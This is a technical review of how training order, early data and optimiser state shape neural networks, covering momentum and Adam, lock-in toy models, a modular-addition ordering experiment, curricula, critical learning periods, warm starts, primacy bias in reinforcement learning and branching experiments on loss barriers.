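Plain SGD carries the effect of batch order forward only through the parameters, while momentum also carries it in a running average of past gradients. Suppose this average starts at zero, with $\beta=0.9$, and the model trains on batch A and then batch B. After two steps, the parameters have made 19% of the move that A's gradient will eventually cause and 10% of the move from B's. Swapping the batches swaps these percentages, so the parameters at this point differ at first order in $\eta$.

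Most of this difference is temporary. The stored average keeps moving the parameters on later steps, and with a constant learning rate each gradient $g$ eventually contributes its full $-\eta g$. Once both batches have decayed out of the average, only the smaller effect of curvature remains. If someone clears the average after two steps, however, the rest of each gradient's contribution is lost and the first-order difference stays. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend that researchers report whether they carried over or reset stored averages when a run moves from one phase to another, such as from pretraining to fine-tuning.

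Adam, the optimiser behind much of modern training, keeps two running averages for each parameter. One is the average gradient $\hat m$, and the other is the average squared gradient $\hat v$, both corrected for starting at zero. Its step is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large gradient therefore makes later steps smaller. At the usual setting of 0.999 for the second average, the weight of a past squared gradient takes about 693 steps to halve.

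With Adam, the order of batches can change the result at first order in the learning rate $\eta$, even when the loss has no curvature. Suppose two batches have constant gradients of 1 and 10 for some parameter, with momentum turned off to simplify the arithmetic. If the small gradient comes first, the two steps have lengths $\eta$ and $1.41\eta$, so the parameter moves $2.41\eta$. If the large gradient comes first, the lengths are $\eta$ and $0.14\eta$, so the parameter moves $1.14\eta$, and later steps do not make up the difference.

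Some networks also store history outside the optimiser. Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, rescales the activity of units and keeps running averages of that activity's mean and variance for use after training. Two networks with identical weights can therefore give different outputs if their recent training batches differed.

### A lock-in example with two features

A small model shows how early data can fix a rule that later data neither require nor correct. Its inputs are two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is

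$$f(x_1,x_2)=u_1^2x_1+u_2^2x_2$$

The target is always 1, and both weights start at 0.01. Under gradient flow on the squared error $(1-f)^2$, each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=4(1-f)\,x_i\,u_i$$

The program first trains on examples with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The weight $u_1$ grows, while $u_2$ has a rate of zero and stays at 0.01. When $u_1^2$ reaches 0.9, the program switches to examples in which both features equal 1. Both weights now grow at the same relative rate, $4(1-f)$, so their ratio stays fixed. Growth stops when $u_1^2+u_2^2=1$, which gives

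$$u_2^2=\frac{0.0001}{0.9+0.0001}\approx0.0001$$

If the run begins with $x_2$ alone instead, the result is reversed, with $u_2^2$ close to 1 and $u_1^2$ close to 0.0001. If it trains on both features from the start, the weights stay equal and each square ends at 0.5.

All three models output 1 when both features are present, so no test on examples like those of the second phase can tell them apart. On $x_2$ alone, the model that started with $x_1$ outputs about 0, the model that started with $x_2$ outputs about 1, and the jointly trained model outputs 0.5. They have different structural solutions, and the early data made the difference. (The first two runs saw different early examples, so this is an effect of content as well as order.)

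More training on the second-phase examples changes nothing, because the error is already zero. A penalty on large weights does not help either, since $u_1^2+u_2^2$ is the same for every solution and the penalty shrinks both weights at the same relative rate.

The lock-in lasts only while more than one solution fits the later data. Late examples that show $x_2$ alone, still with a target of 1, undo it. The model's error on them is almost 1, so $u_2$ starts to grow again. Training only on these examples brings $u_2^2$ to 0.9 in about 99% of the time that $u_1^2$ needed in the first phase. If they are mixed with examples that show both features, $u_2^2$ approaches 1 and $u_1$ shrinks towards zero, because no other solution fits both kinds of example.

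The recovery can still be slow. If only 1% of the late examples show $x_2$ alone, it takes roughly a hundred times as long as it would if all of them did, so a run of ordinary length might end first. Recovery also requires that $u_2$ never reached exactly zero, because its rate of change there is zero whatever examples come later.

### An experiment on modular addition

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small, two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from the same starting weights with each of four orderings of the training examples. The task was addition modulo 9973, in which sums start again from 0 at 9973, like the hours on a clock. The training set contained 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, and the test set contained a million others. Training stopped at 99.5% test accuracy or after 5,000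 epochs.

| Order of the examples | Test accuracy | Epochs | Ordering share of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride: sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, then by the number itself; same order every epoch | 99.5% | 487 | 83% |
| Fixed random: one random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 | 84% |
| Reshuffled: a new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 | 87% |
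| Sorted by answer: same order every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 | 89% |

The reshuffled run memorised its training examples but barely beat the chance level of 0.01% on unseen ones. The run sorted by answer did not learn even the training examples. Each of its batches covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, so each batch pulled the network towards different outputs from the last.

LeDoux's explanation starts from the term $\eta H_B\nabla L_A$ in the two-step expansion. Such terms can point in a consistent direction and accumulate if every epoch uses the same order, but they mostly cancel if the order changes each epoch, because their directions then vary.

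The strongest evidence that the arrangement of the data affected the solution, and not only the speed of learning, is how the stride model represents numbers. A network can do modular addition by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles. The frequency is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 9972 wrap round the circle. By the third epoch, the strongest frequency in the stride model's representation was 101, which places numbers that are 99 apart at almost the same angle. The same frequency was strongest for all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed gave different starting weights and a different sample of pairs. In shorter runs, strides of 50 and 150 produced frequencies of 199 and 66, as LeDoux had predicted by dividing 9973 by the stride.

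It is less clear that the *sequence* of batches was responsible. LeDoux acknowledges that changing the order of examples also changes which ones share a batch. With about 30 training pairs for each first number, a stride batch of 256 contains eight or nine first numbers, mostly spaced 99 apart, so the spacing is present within each batch as well as between batches. Shuffling the order of the batches while keeping their contents fixed would separate the effect of batch order from the effect of batch contents.

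The ordering share in the table comes from a decomposition of the gradient. LeDoux recorded the average gradient $g$ over an epoch, returned to the weights from the start of that epoch, and ran three more epochs from there with new shuffles. The average gradient of these three gives what LeDoux calls the content direction. The part of $g$ along this direction is the content component, and the rest, at right angles to it, is the ordering component. The share is

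$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{ordering}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The measured share is nearly the same for all four orders, so it can't be used to tell whether an order helps the network, hinders it or has effects that cancel out over time. LeDoux also calls the measured share a lower bound, but it seems to be an upper bound, because three shuffles give only a noisy estimate of the content direction, and a slightly wrong direction captures less of the true content. If the noise in separate shuffles is unrelated, a measured share of 87% for the reshuffled run corresponds to a true share of about 74%, which would still be most of the squared gradient.

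The large gap in accuracy comes from one independent researcher's preprint on one task. Within 700 epochs, all six fixed-random runs and five of six stride runs succeeded, while the sixth stride run stalled at 20–25% accuracy. LeDoux ran the reshuffled and sorted-by-answer orders with only one seed each. The reshuffled run's failure is plausible, because earlier work on smaller primes found that networks trained this way need about 25–35% of all pairs. But all four orders used the same learning rate and weight penalty, and other settings might suit reshuffled data better. LeDoux also saw changes late in the reshuffled run that might have been the start of generalisation. The code, seeds and final weights are public, so others can check the result.

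With more data, order affected how fast the network learned but not whether it learned. LeDoux repeated the comparison on addition modulo 97, with 26.5% of all pairs and five seeds per order. With a strong weight penalty, both fixed orders took 230 epochs on average and reshuffling took 253. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the stride order took 1,375 epochs, the fixed random order 1,206 and reshuffling 1,776.

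LeDoux also warns that an arbitrary fixed order may work only in modular arithmetic, where almost any repeated order contains periodic patterns that the network can use. Because each order lasted for the whole run, the experiment does not show whether the order of the *early* epochs had a special influence. One could test this by switching a run from a fixed order to reshuffling after a few epochs and comparing it with a run that made the opposite switch.

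The preprint also cites evidence from more ordinary tasks. GraB, a method that Lu and colleagues published in 2022, uses gradients from earlier epochs to choose the order of the data in the next one, and it reduced the loss faster than reshuffling on image and language tasks. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who controls only the order of the data can degrade or manipulate a model.

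### Curricula

The most common deliberate change of order is a curriculum, which presents easy examples before hard ones. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether this helps. In their method, training starts on part of the data set and adds examples on a schedule, either from easy to hard, from hard to easy (an anti-curriculum), or in random order. The random order shows how much of any benefit comes just from increasing the number of examples during training.

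Wu and colleagues tested 180 schedules with each of the three orders on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, using three seeds per combination. Many combinations beat the average of ordinary training, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck. They therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. No order or schedule was significantly better than this baseline, and the random order did as well as the other two.

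In these experiments, the anti-curriculum made the networks learn hard images sooner, but their final accuracy was about the same. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the networks followed the same rules, however.

The order in which networks learn images is also partly independent of the order in which they see them. Wu and colleagues found that networks of similar design, trained with ordinary shuffling, learned the images in much the same order across runs. A curriculum from easy to hard images therefore largely repeats the order in which the network would learn them anyway.

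Curricula helped when training was short. There was no gain at 17,600 steps, but at 1,760 steps the easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training, and at 352 steps its advantage was larger. This fits the idea that order effects fade with further training on the same data. At 352 steps the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the easy-to-hard gain came from concentrating training on a small pool of examples.

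Curricula also helped when Wu and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the images wrong labels. But with 20% and 60% wrong labels, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images, so the benefit came from selecting data and is little evidence about the effect of order.

LeDoux suggests that Wu and colleagues found so little effect of order because they reshuffled the examples within each stage, which would make the order effects cancel. The results may also differ because the image networks had enough data to learn well in any order, while LeDoux's network had to fill in 99.7% of an addition table. The effect of order was much smaller in LeDoux's results modulo 97, which supports this second explanation. Wu and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusions to tasks unlike theirs.

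Theoretical results are similarly mixed. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) analyses a simple model in which one network learns from another's answers. On a fixed data set, a curriculum gave no benefit under the standard training method, but it did help after the researchers added priors to the learning procedure.

More recent experiments on language models have also produced conflicting results. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studied a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training scored 8.15 on average, and training in nine stages with randomly assigned examples scored 8.08. Ordering the stages by one measure of difficulty raised the score about 0.2 points above the random version, and adding a second measure raised it another 0.2. The random result was consistent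 over five different assignments, so an unlucky assignment is unlikely to explain the gap.

*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found a smaller effect of order. It trained a language model to write code for neural networks in five steps, which followed either a planned order or a random one. The random order matched or beat the planned order's best score at three of the five steps and was clearly worse at only one (0.258 against 0.322). Scores under the random order varied more from epoch to epoch. The experiment used only one random order, so it can't show how much the results would vary with another.

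## Experiments that change the early data and then restore it

To find out whether early data have a special influence, researchers temporarily alter the data early in training, then restore the normal data and continue training. They compare the result with a control run that sees only normal data. To test for a critical period, they also compare it with a run that gets the same alteration later. The altered run should get at least as many normal epochs as the control. Otherwise, it may do worse simply because it saw less normal data.

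The design of these experiments comes from biology. In 1963, Wiesel and Hubel reported that closing one eye of a young kitten permanently damages sight in that eye. The usual explanation is that chemical changes make the brain less adaptable with age. Neural networks have no such chemistry, so a critical period in a network must have another cause.

### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a childhood cataract in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank every picture from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which destroys the fine detail. They then restored the sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, so the classifier had as many epochs of sharp images as the control.

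If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network did much worse than the control, with up to three times the error. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and little or none when it began late.

After a period of upside-down images or swapped labels, the network soon caught up with the control. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues propose that blur does more harm because it teaches the network that pictures have no fine structure. In support of this, the network's first layer contained only filters for smooth patterns after a long period of blur, and the sharp images that followed did not produce the fine-grained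 filters that the control had. Disturbances of equal length can therefore have different effects, depending on the content of the early data.

The harm also depends on what the network has to do afterwards. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) cites a hypothesis that infants' poor early eyesight is useful because it pushes the brain to combine information over larger areas. Such a benefit might not show up in accuracy on sharp images.

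### The falling learning rate

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could overcome the damage. Their evidence comes from 160 further epochs under a particular learning-rate schedule. In the main experiment, the rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, including the blurred ones. After 60 blurred epochs, it was 16% of its starting value, so the rate in each of the 160 sharp epochs was 16% of the control's rate after the same number of sharp epochs.

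This learning rate schedule could produce a critical period even if the network's ability to learn never changed. When the images are blurred early in training, the network learns from them in large steps and has only small steps left to undo the effects after the blur is removed. If the blur begins at epoch 100, the learning rate is already below 5% of its starting value, so the blur can't change the network much.

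Achille and colleagues also ran the experiment at a constant learning rate. The blur still caused lasting harm, although the critical period was longer, so the falling rate can't be the only cause. But the constant rate was 0.001, which the falling schedule doesn't reach until about epoch 128, so a low rate could still explain the harm.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Pawlak reproduced the blur effect with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the normal images returned almost closed the gap to the control. In general, higher rates after the switch gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of degraded images widened the gap, because the original schedule's rate was still higher than 0.001 at those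 points.

Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came from the schedule, though a small gap remained. The result comes from a single-author preprint that used one data set.

In other experiments, Pawlak degraded the early images of only some classes. The final network confused those classes with the clean ones even where its overall accuracy stayed high, so average accuracy can hide the damage. He concludes that resetting the learning rate helps less in this case, but he gives no accuracy figures for the comparison. The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of damage. At moderate strength, changes to brightness or colour saturation caused no measurable loss, while pixelation, random noise and JPEG compression lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points.

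### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues looked for the cause of the critical period in the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Let $p_w(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)^{T}\big]$$

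where $x$ comes from the data set and $y$ from the network's own predictions. A small change $\delta$ to the weights changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12\delta^TF\delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the researchers used its trace, which is the average squared length of the gradient $\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)$.

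In normal training, the trace rose steeply during the first epochs, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. Achille and colleagues describe this as memorisation followed by forgetting, in which the network discards details it doesn't need. The network's sensitivity to a 40-epoch blur rose and fell at about the same time as the trace. They suggest that the network passes through narrow, highly curved parts of the loss surface on its way to a broad valley, and that it gets trapped if it enters the wrong valley.

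They also measured the Fisher information in each layer. Without blur, the middle layers had the most. With blur until epoch 100, it was concentrated in the top layers and stayed there after the sharp images returned. If the blur ended earlier, the network partly reorganised. Upside-down images did not change the pattern.

The layer measurements fit the smooth filters well, but the rise and fall of total Fisher information is harder to interpret. Its match with sensitivity is a correlation between two curves that each rise and fall once, after fitting three adjustable constants. Fisher information can also fall simply because a network has become confident about its training images, even if it has forgotten nothing. For example, if a model has one weight $w$ and predicts "yes" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $w=0$, where the model is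 undecided, and 0.018 at $w=4$, where it is 98% sure.

### Early regularisation

The same design works for parts of training other than the data. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched two common aids to generalisation on and off: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping and mirroring the images.

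With weight decay throughout training, ResNet-18 reached about 5% test error on CIFAR-10. Stopping weight decay after 100 epochs made no difference, but starting it only at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7%. Applying it for only 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at the start of training, 1.39 at epoch 25 and 0.24 at epoch 50. Data augmentation had much the same effect whenever it was applied, so the critical period depends on the intervention.

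Switching weight decay on or off late in training considerably changed the size of the networks' weights but barely affected test accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues infer that early training leads a network to a region of parameter space with many solutions that generalise about equally well.

The falling learning rate complicates this result too. Each training step shrinks the weights in proportion to the penalty times the learning rate, and the rate again fell by 3% per epoch. Weight decay therefore applied only 22% as much shrinkage from epoch 50 to 100 as in the first 50 epochs. A schedule with sudden tenfold cuts every 60 epochs gave similar results, but its rate also fell early. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.001 and called the outcome inconclusive, because test error was almost twice as high as under the other schedules.

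Golatkar and colleagues also found that weight decay raised the early peak in Fisher information and made the network better, whereas in the blur experiments, blur raised Fisher information and made the network worse. Across their runs, the peak had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, while the final value had a correlation of only 0.29. They suggest that too little and too much curvature may both be harmful. A high peak alone isn't enough to judge whether early training has gone well.

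Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to locate the end of the critical period during a run. They track how far the weight vector has turned from its starting direction:

$$1-\frac{\theta_0\cdot\theta_i}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert}$$

They plot this distance against the epoch, with both axes rescaled, and mark the end of the critical period where the slope over five epochs reaches 45 degrees. They based this threshold on their initial experiments. At that point they stop using three altered copies of every image, or start training on a subset of the data. This cut training time by up to 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method finds when extra augmentation stops being useful, but it doesn't test whether a network could recover from bad early data.

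### Learning from two sources

A temporary change can also have a lasting effect on a network's internal organisation while changing its accuracy little. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto cut each CIFAR-10 image in half and fed the two halves into separate pathways, whose outputs the network added together. They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained for 180 normal epochs.

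To see which half a unit responded to, they held one half fixed, varied the other and measured how much the unit's activity varied. If $V_A$ is the variance caused by changes to the left half and $V_B$ the variance caused by changes to the right, the score is

$$\frac{V_A-V_B}{V_A+V_B}$$

A score near 0 means a unit uses both halves equally, and a score near 1 or −1 means it uses only one. After normal training, most scores were near 0. After a long enough early blur, the final units responded only to the half that had been sharp from the start. Accuracy suffered much less, because one half of an image is often enough to classify it.

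In another experiment, both halves were sharp, but early in training they came from different images, and the correct label was one image's label, picked at random. The final network had some units for the left half and some for the right, but almost none that combined them.

This separation reduced accuracy in a task that required both sources. The researchers trained a transformer to recognise actions from two frames of a video, so the movement between frames helped to identify the action. Pairing frames from unrelated videos for a period early in training cut final accuracy by up to 20%. The harm nearly disappeared when they first trained the network to fill in hidden patches of the two frames, a task in which each frame provides information about the other, and then fine-tuned it on the actions for 20 epochs. The harm from early mismatched data therefore depends on the training objective.

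### A critical period in a linear network

Kleinman and colleagues suspected that competition between the sources was responsible. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) isolated this competition in a linear network trained with a constant learning rate. The network sends the same input through two pathways, A and B, which each multiply it by a series of matrices. It then adds their outputs.

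With suitable starting weights, the equations separate into one small system for each feature, a pattern that links inputs to outputs. In the simplest case, all $D$ layers of pathway A have the same weight $a$ for the feature, and all $D$ layers of pathway B have the weight $b$. The pathways contribute $a^D$ and $b^D$ to the output, and the sum should equal the feature's true strength $s$. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, gradient flow gives

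$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^{D-1}\,(s-a^D-b^D),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=b^{D-1}\,(s-a^D-b^D)$$

The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share. Whatever A learns leaves less for B, and both stop learning when the error reaches zero. The factor in front of the bracket makes the larger weight grow faster. With two layers, the ratio of the weights still stays fixed, as in the two-feature example. With three or more layers, the larger weight also grows faster relative to its size, so the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller one increases.

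Suppose $s=1$ and both weights start at 0.1, but B can't learn until A's weight reaches 0.2, after which both pathways train freely. B ends up supplying 20% of the output with two layers, 0.5% with three and 0.02% with four. Blocking B after the network has learned the feature changes nothing, because the error is already zero. The network therefore has a critical period that depends on depth, even without ageing, a falling learning rate or non-linearity.

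Simulations of a network with four layers per pathway agreed with the equations. Blocking B for the first 150 epochs left A with every feature. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the weakest features, which the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had a negligible effect.

Kleinman and colleagues also showed that the blocked pathway could still learn. They blocked B for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from A. Once B was unblocked, it learned only that feature. The neuroscientist R. W. Guillery found the same in animals in 1972, when he damaged part of the good eye's retina and the deprived eye took over the corresponding area.

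However, all the finished networks in this model compute the same function, so the model explains a lasting difference in internal organisation but no loss of accuracy. To study the loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network fills in a table of numbers from some of its entries. The tables were 100×100 and had low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. A rank-5 table of this size depends on only 975 free numbers, so 2,000 known entries can be enough to recover it. But many tables of higher rank also fit those entries.

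A three-layer linear network with small random starting weights tends to find the low-rank solution, and its average squared error was 0.0001 in experiments by Kleinman and colleagues. They first trained the network on a rank-10 table, then on a rank-5 table for 30,000 more epochs. If they switched tables after the network had learned many of the first table's patterns, the network kept more than five patterns and filled in the missing entries badly. Switching earlier, up to about epoch 10,000, did not cause this problem.

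With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the network recovered no matter how long the first phase lasted. The harm therefore lasted only when several solutions fit the later data. The learning rate was constant at 0.2, so a falling rate can't have caused the harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether a higher rate would have helped.

### Warm starts

Early data can do harm even when nothing is wrong with them. A warm start begins training on an enlarged data set from the weights of a model trained on the older data, which ought to save time. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of the data until they had learned it, then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on everything from fresh random weights. Their results on unseen CIFAR-10 images were:

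| Model and optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The warm-started ResNet generalised less well but could still fit new data, since it fitted the training images perfectly. A few epochs of training on half the data were enough to harm it. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, which has a convex loss.

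Ash and Adams tried to close the gap with other learning rates and batch sizes. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from, so the effect of the first phase had largely been lost. Penalties on large weights helped warm and fresh starts alike, so the gap remained.

Their own remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight once before training on the enlarged data set:

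$$\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+p$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $p$ is a small random number. In a simple network with ReLU units, no constant terms and no batch normalisation, shrinking all the weights makes the predictions less confident but does not change the top choice for each image. Old examples then produce sizeable gradients again, whereas in an ordinary warm start the new examples dominate the gradients. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrinking with $\lambda=0.6$ gave the same accuracy as a fresh start in much less time. Shrinking also makes later steps larger relative to the weights, which may partly explain why it works.

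Two experiments from 2025 support this connection with step size. Pawlak treated a warm start, in which the network trains first on only 1,000 images, as another kind of early deficit, and found that resetting the learning rate closed the gap completely. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that a warm-start gap also closed after raising the effective learning rate, which is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights.

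In these image experiments, most of the harm thus depends on training at a low learning rate after the data change. A low rate preserves both the useful and the harmful parts of early learning, while a high enough rate erases much of both. A trainer can therefore remove the harm, though this sometimes takes nearly as much training as starting again. The harm lasts under an ordinary schedule, which only lowers the rate.

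No remedy is best for every network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that penalties on large weights worked well for most small models but gave no advantage for the larger VGG-16. Shrink and perturb worked well for VGG-16 but helped the smaller models only slightly. Remedies also need to be tested on networks trained from scratch. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised accuracy by 10.9 points in warm-started networks and by 10.1 points in fresh ones, so hardly any of the gain came from repairing the warm start.

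### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent usually stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so the earliest experience gets the most use. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

In an extreme test of the effect, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them for 100,000 updates. It then trained normally, but after almost a million more steps it had still not recovered.

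An agent that performs poorly also collects poor data, so its later experience could have caused the failure. To check this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed poorly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the first agent's parameters.

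Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers fast because the agent still has its data. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the final layer raised a standard average score from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, resets raised the average from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. The 95% intervals overlapped for the first control algorithm but were clearly separate for the second and for Atari. Resets brought no major benefit on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, because the ordinary agent already did well.

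Raising the learning rate can also help here. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports significant improvements for agents that make many updates per step. It also reports that high rates cause much more instability in these agents than in image classification, so the rate has to come down faster.

### Attachment and lost ability to learn

A network that does badly after its data changes may have kept an old solution that still fits, or it may have become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem, which they call loss of plasticity, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on long series of tasks, some based on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and found that networks trained with standard methods gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until deep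 networks did no better than a shallow one.

Critical periods can occur without loss of plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in such networks. For example, the pathway that learned the one feature its rival lacked was still able to learn, but it had no remaining error from which to learn the others.

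To tell whether a network is stuck at an old solution or has lost plasticity, a researcher can train it and a fresh network on a new task where the old solution is useless. If the old network learns the task as well as the fresh one, its earlier trouble was that it was stuck at the old solution. If it learns more slowly or reaches a worse result, it has lost plasticity.

Primacy bias could involve an old solution that persists or a loss of plasticity, where the network learns less easily. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity may be the cause, since an agent's data change whenever its behaviour does. The paper proposes continual backpropagation, which combines gradient descent with continual resets of selected units. A reset both removes an old solution and restores fresh weights that learn easily, so we can't tell from its success which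 problem the agent had.

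## Branching experiments: when a run's final basin is settled

Experiments that alter early data can reveal a lasting effect, but the length of the critical period depends on the alteration. Branching experiments keep the data set unchanged and identify the step after which the remaining noise in a run can no longer change its final basin.

### How a branching experiment works

Researchers train one network up to step $t$ and then copy it. They train the copies to the end with different training noise, such as different batch orders and random alterations to the images. They then measure the loss barrier between the finished copies, and repeat this for other values of $t$. If copies made at step 100 end with a high barrier between them, but copies made at step 1,000 do not, the basin was settled between those steps.

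The loss $(w^2-1)^2$, which has valleys at −1 and 1, gives a simple example. A run starts at $w=0.1$ with a learning rate of 0.01. At the branch, one of the two children gets a push of −0.2 in place of noise. If the run branches at step 18, the parent is at 0.1997, so the push carries that child just past the hilltop at 0, to −0.0003. It ends at −1 and its sibling ends at 1. From step 19 onwards, the parent is above 0.2 and both children end at 1. The loss at step 19 is still 0.92, compared with 0.98 at the start, so the basin is settled for this push before the model has learned much. A larger push of −0.5 can still change the basin at step 44.

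The barrier between two finished children is the most by which the loss of any blend of their weights exceeds the loss interpolated between them. Suppose child A has a loss of 0.10 and child B a loss of 0.14. Blends a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from A to B have losses of 0.60, 1.50 and 0.90. The interpolated losses are 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, so the differences are 0.49, 1.38 and 0.77, and the barrier is 1.38. If the blends' losses equaled the interpolated losses, the barrier would be zero and the children would be linearly mode connected.

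Some researchers subtract the average of the two children's losses instead of the interpolated value. The two versions give almost the same result when the children have nearly equal losses, as they usually do.

### The first results, from 2020

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), while studying how to remove weights from networks. The paper calls a network stable to SGD noise at step $t$ if children that branch there end with a barrier of about zero between them. Standard image models became stable within the first few epochs. From then on, children trained with different noise ended in the same linearly connected region.

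Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several image networks, and found that the basin is settled between 1% and 10% of the way through training. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the barrier nearly vanished when the children branched after two to three epochs, or 1% to 2% of a 160- or 200-epoch run. An appendix covering more networks gives a later figure of around ten epochs.

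A falling learning rate could have produced this result, as in the blur experiments, so Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate. The barrier still fell to near zero within a few epochs.

They also measured the distance between two children's predictions by dividing the share of test images the children labeled differently by the share expected if their errors were independent. For two ten-class models that are each wrong on 10% of images, the expected share is about 19%, so disagreement on 9.5% of images would give a distance of about 0.5. Children that branched early ended up further apart than children that branched late. Two children in the same basin still disagreed on some images, so models that share a basin are not necessarily identical.

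Nor does a settled basin mean that the network has finished learning. Fort and colleagues tracked this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another:

$$\kappa(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^{T}$$

Here $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs for $x$ with respect to all the parameters. The kernel changed quickly while the barrier was still high, then slowly and steadily for the rest of the run. To see how much the later changes mattered, the researchers stopped ordinary training at various epochs and continued with a linearised version of the network, whose kernel cannot change. Switching after three to four epochs gave less than a third of the error of linearised training from the random starting weights. The linearised version did not match full training until the switch came 30 to 90 epochs into the 200-epoch run.

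### One small change, then identical noise

In these experiments the children receive different noise at every remaining step, so the results do not show how small a disturbance can separate them. Kwok and colleagues tested this in 2025 by disturbing one child once and then giving both children the same noise. Without the disturbance, the two finished networks were identical.

They used two kinds of disturbance. A batch perturbation is an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen size. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers to the weights, drawn from the same distribution as the starting weights. They expressed the size of both perturbations as a fraction of the size of the starting weights.

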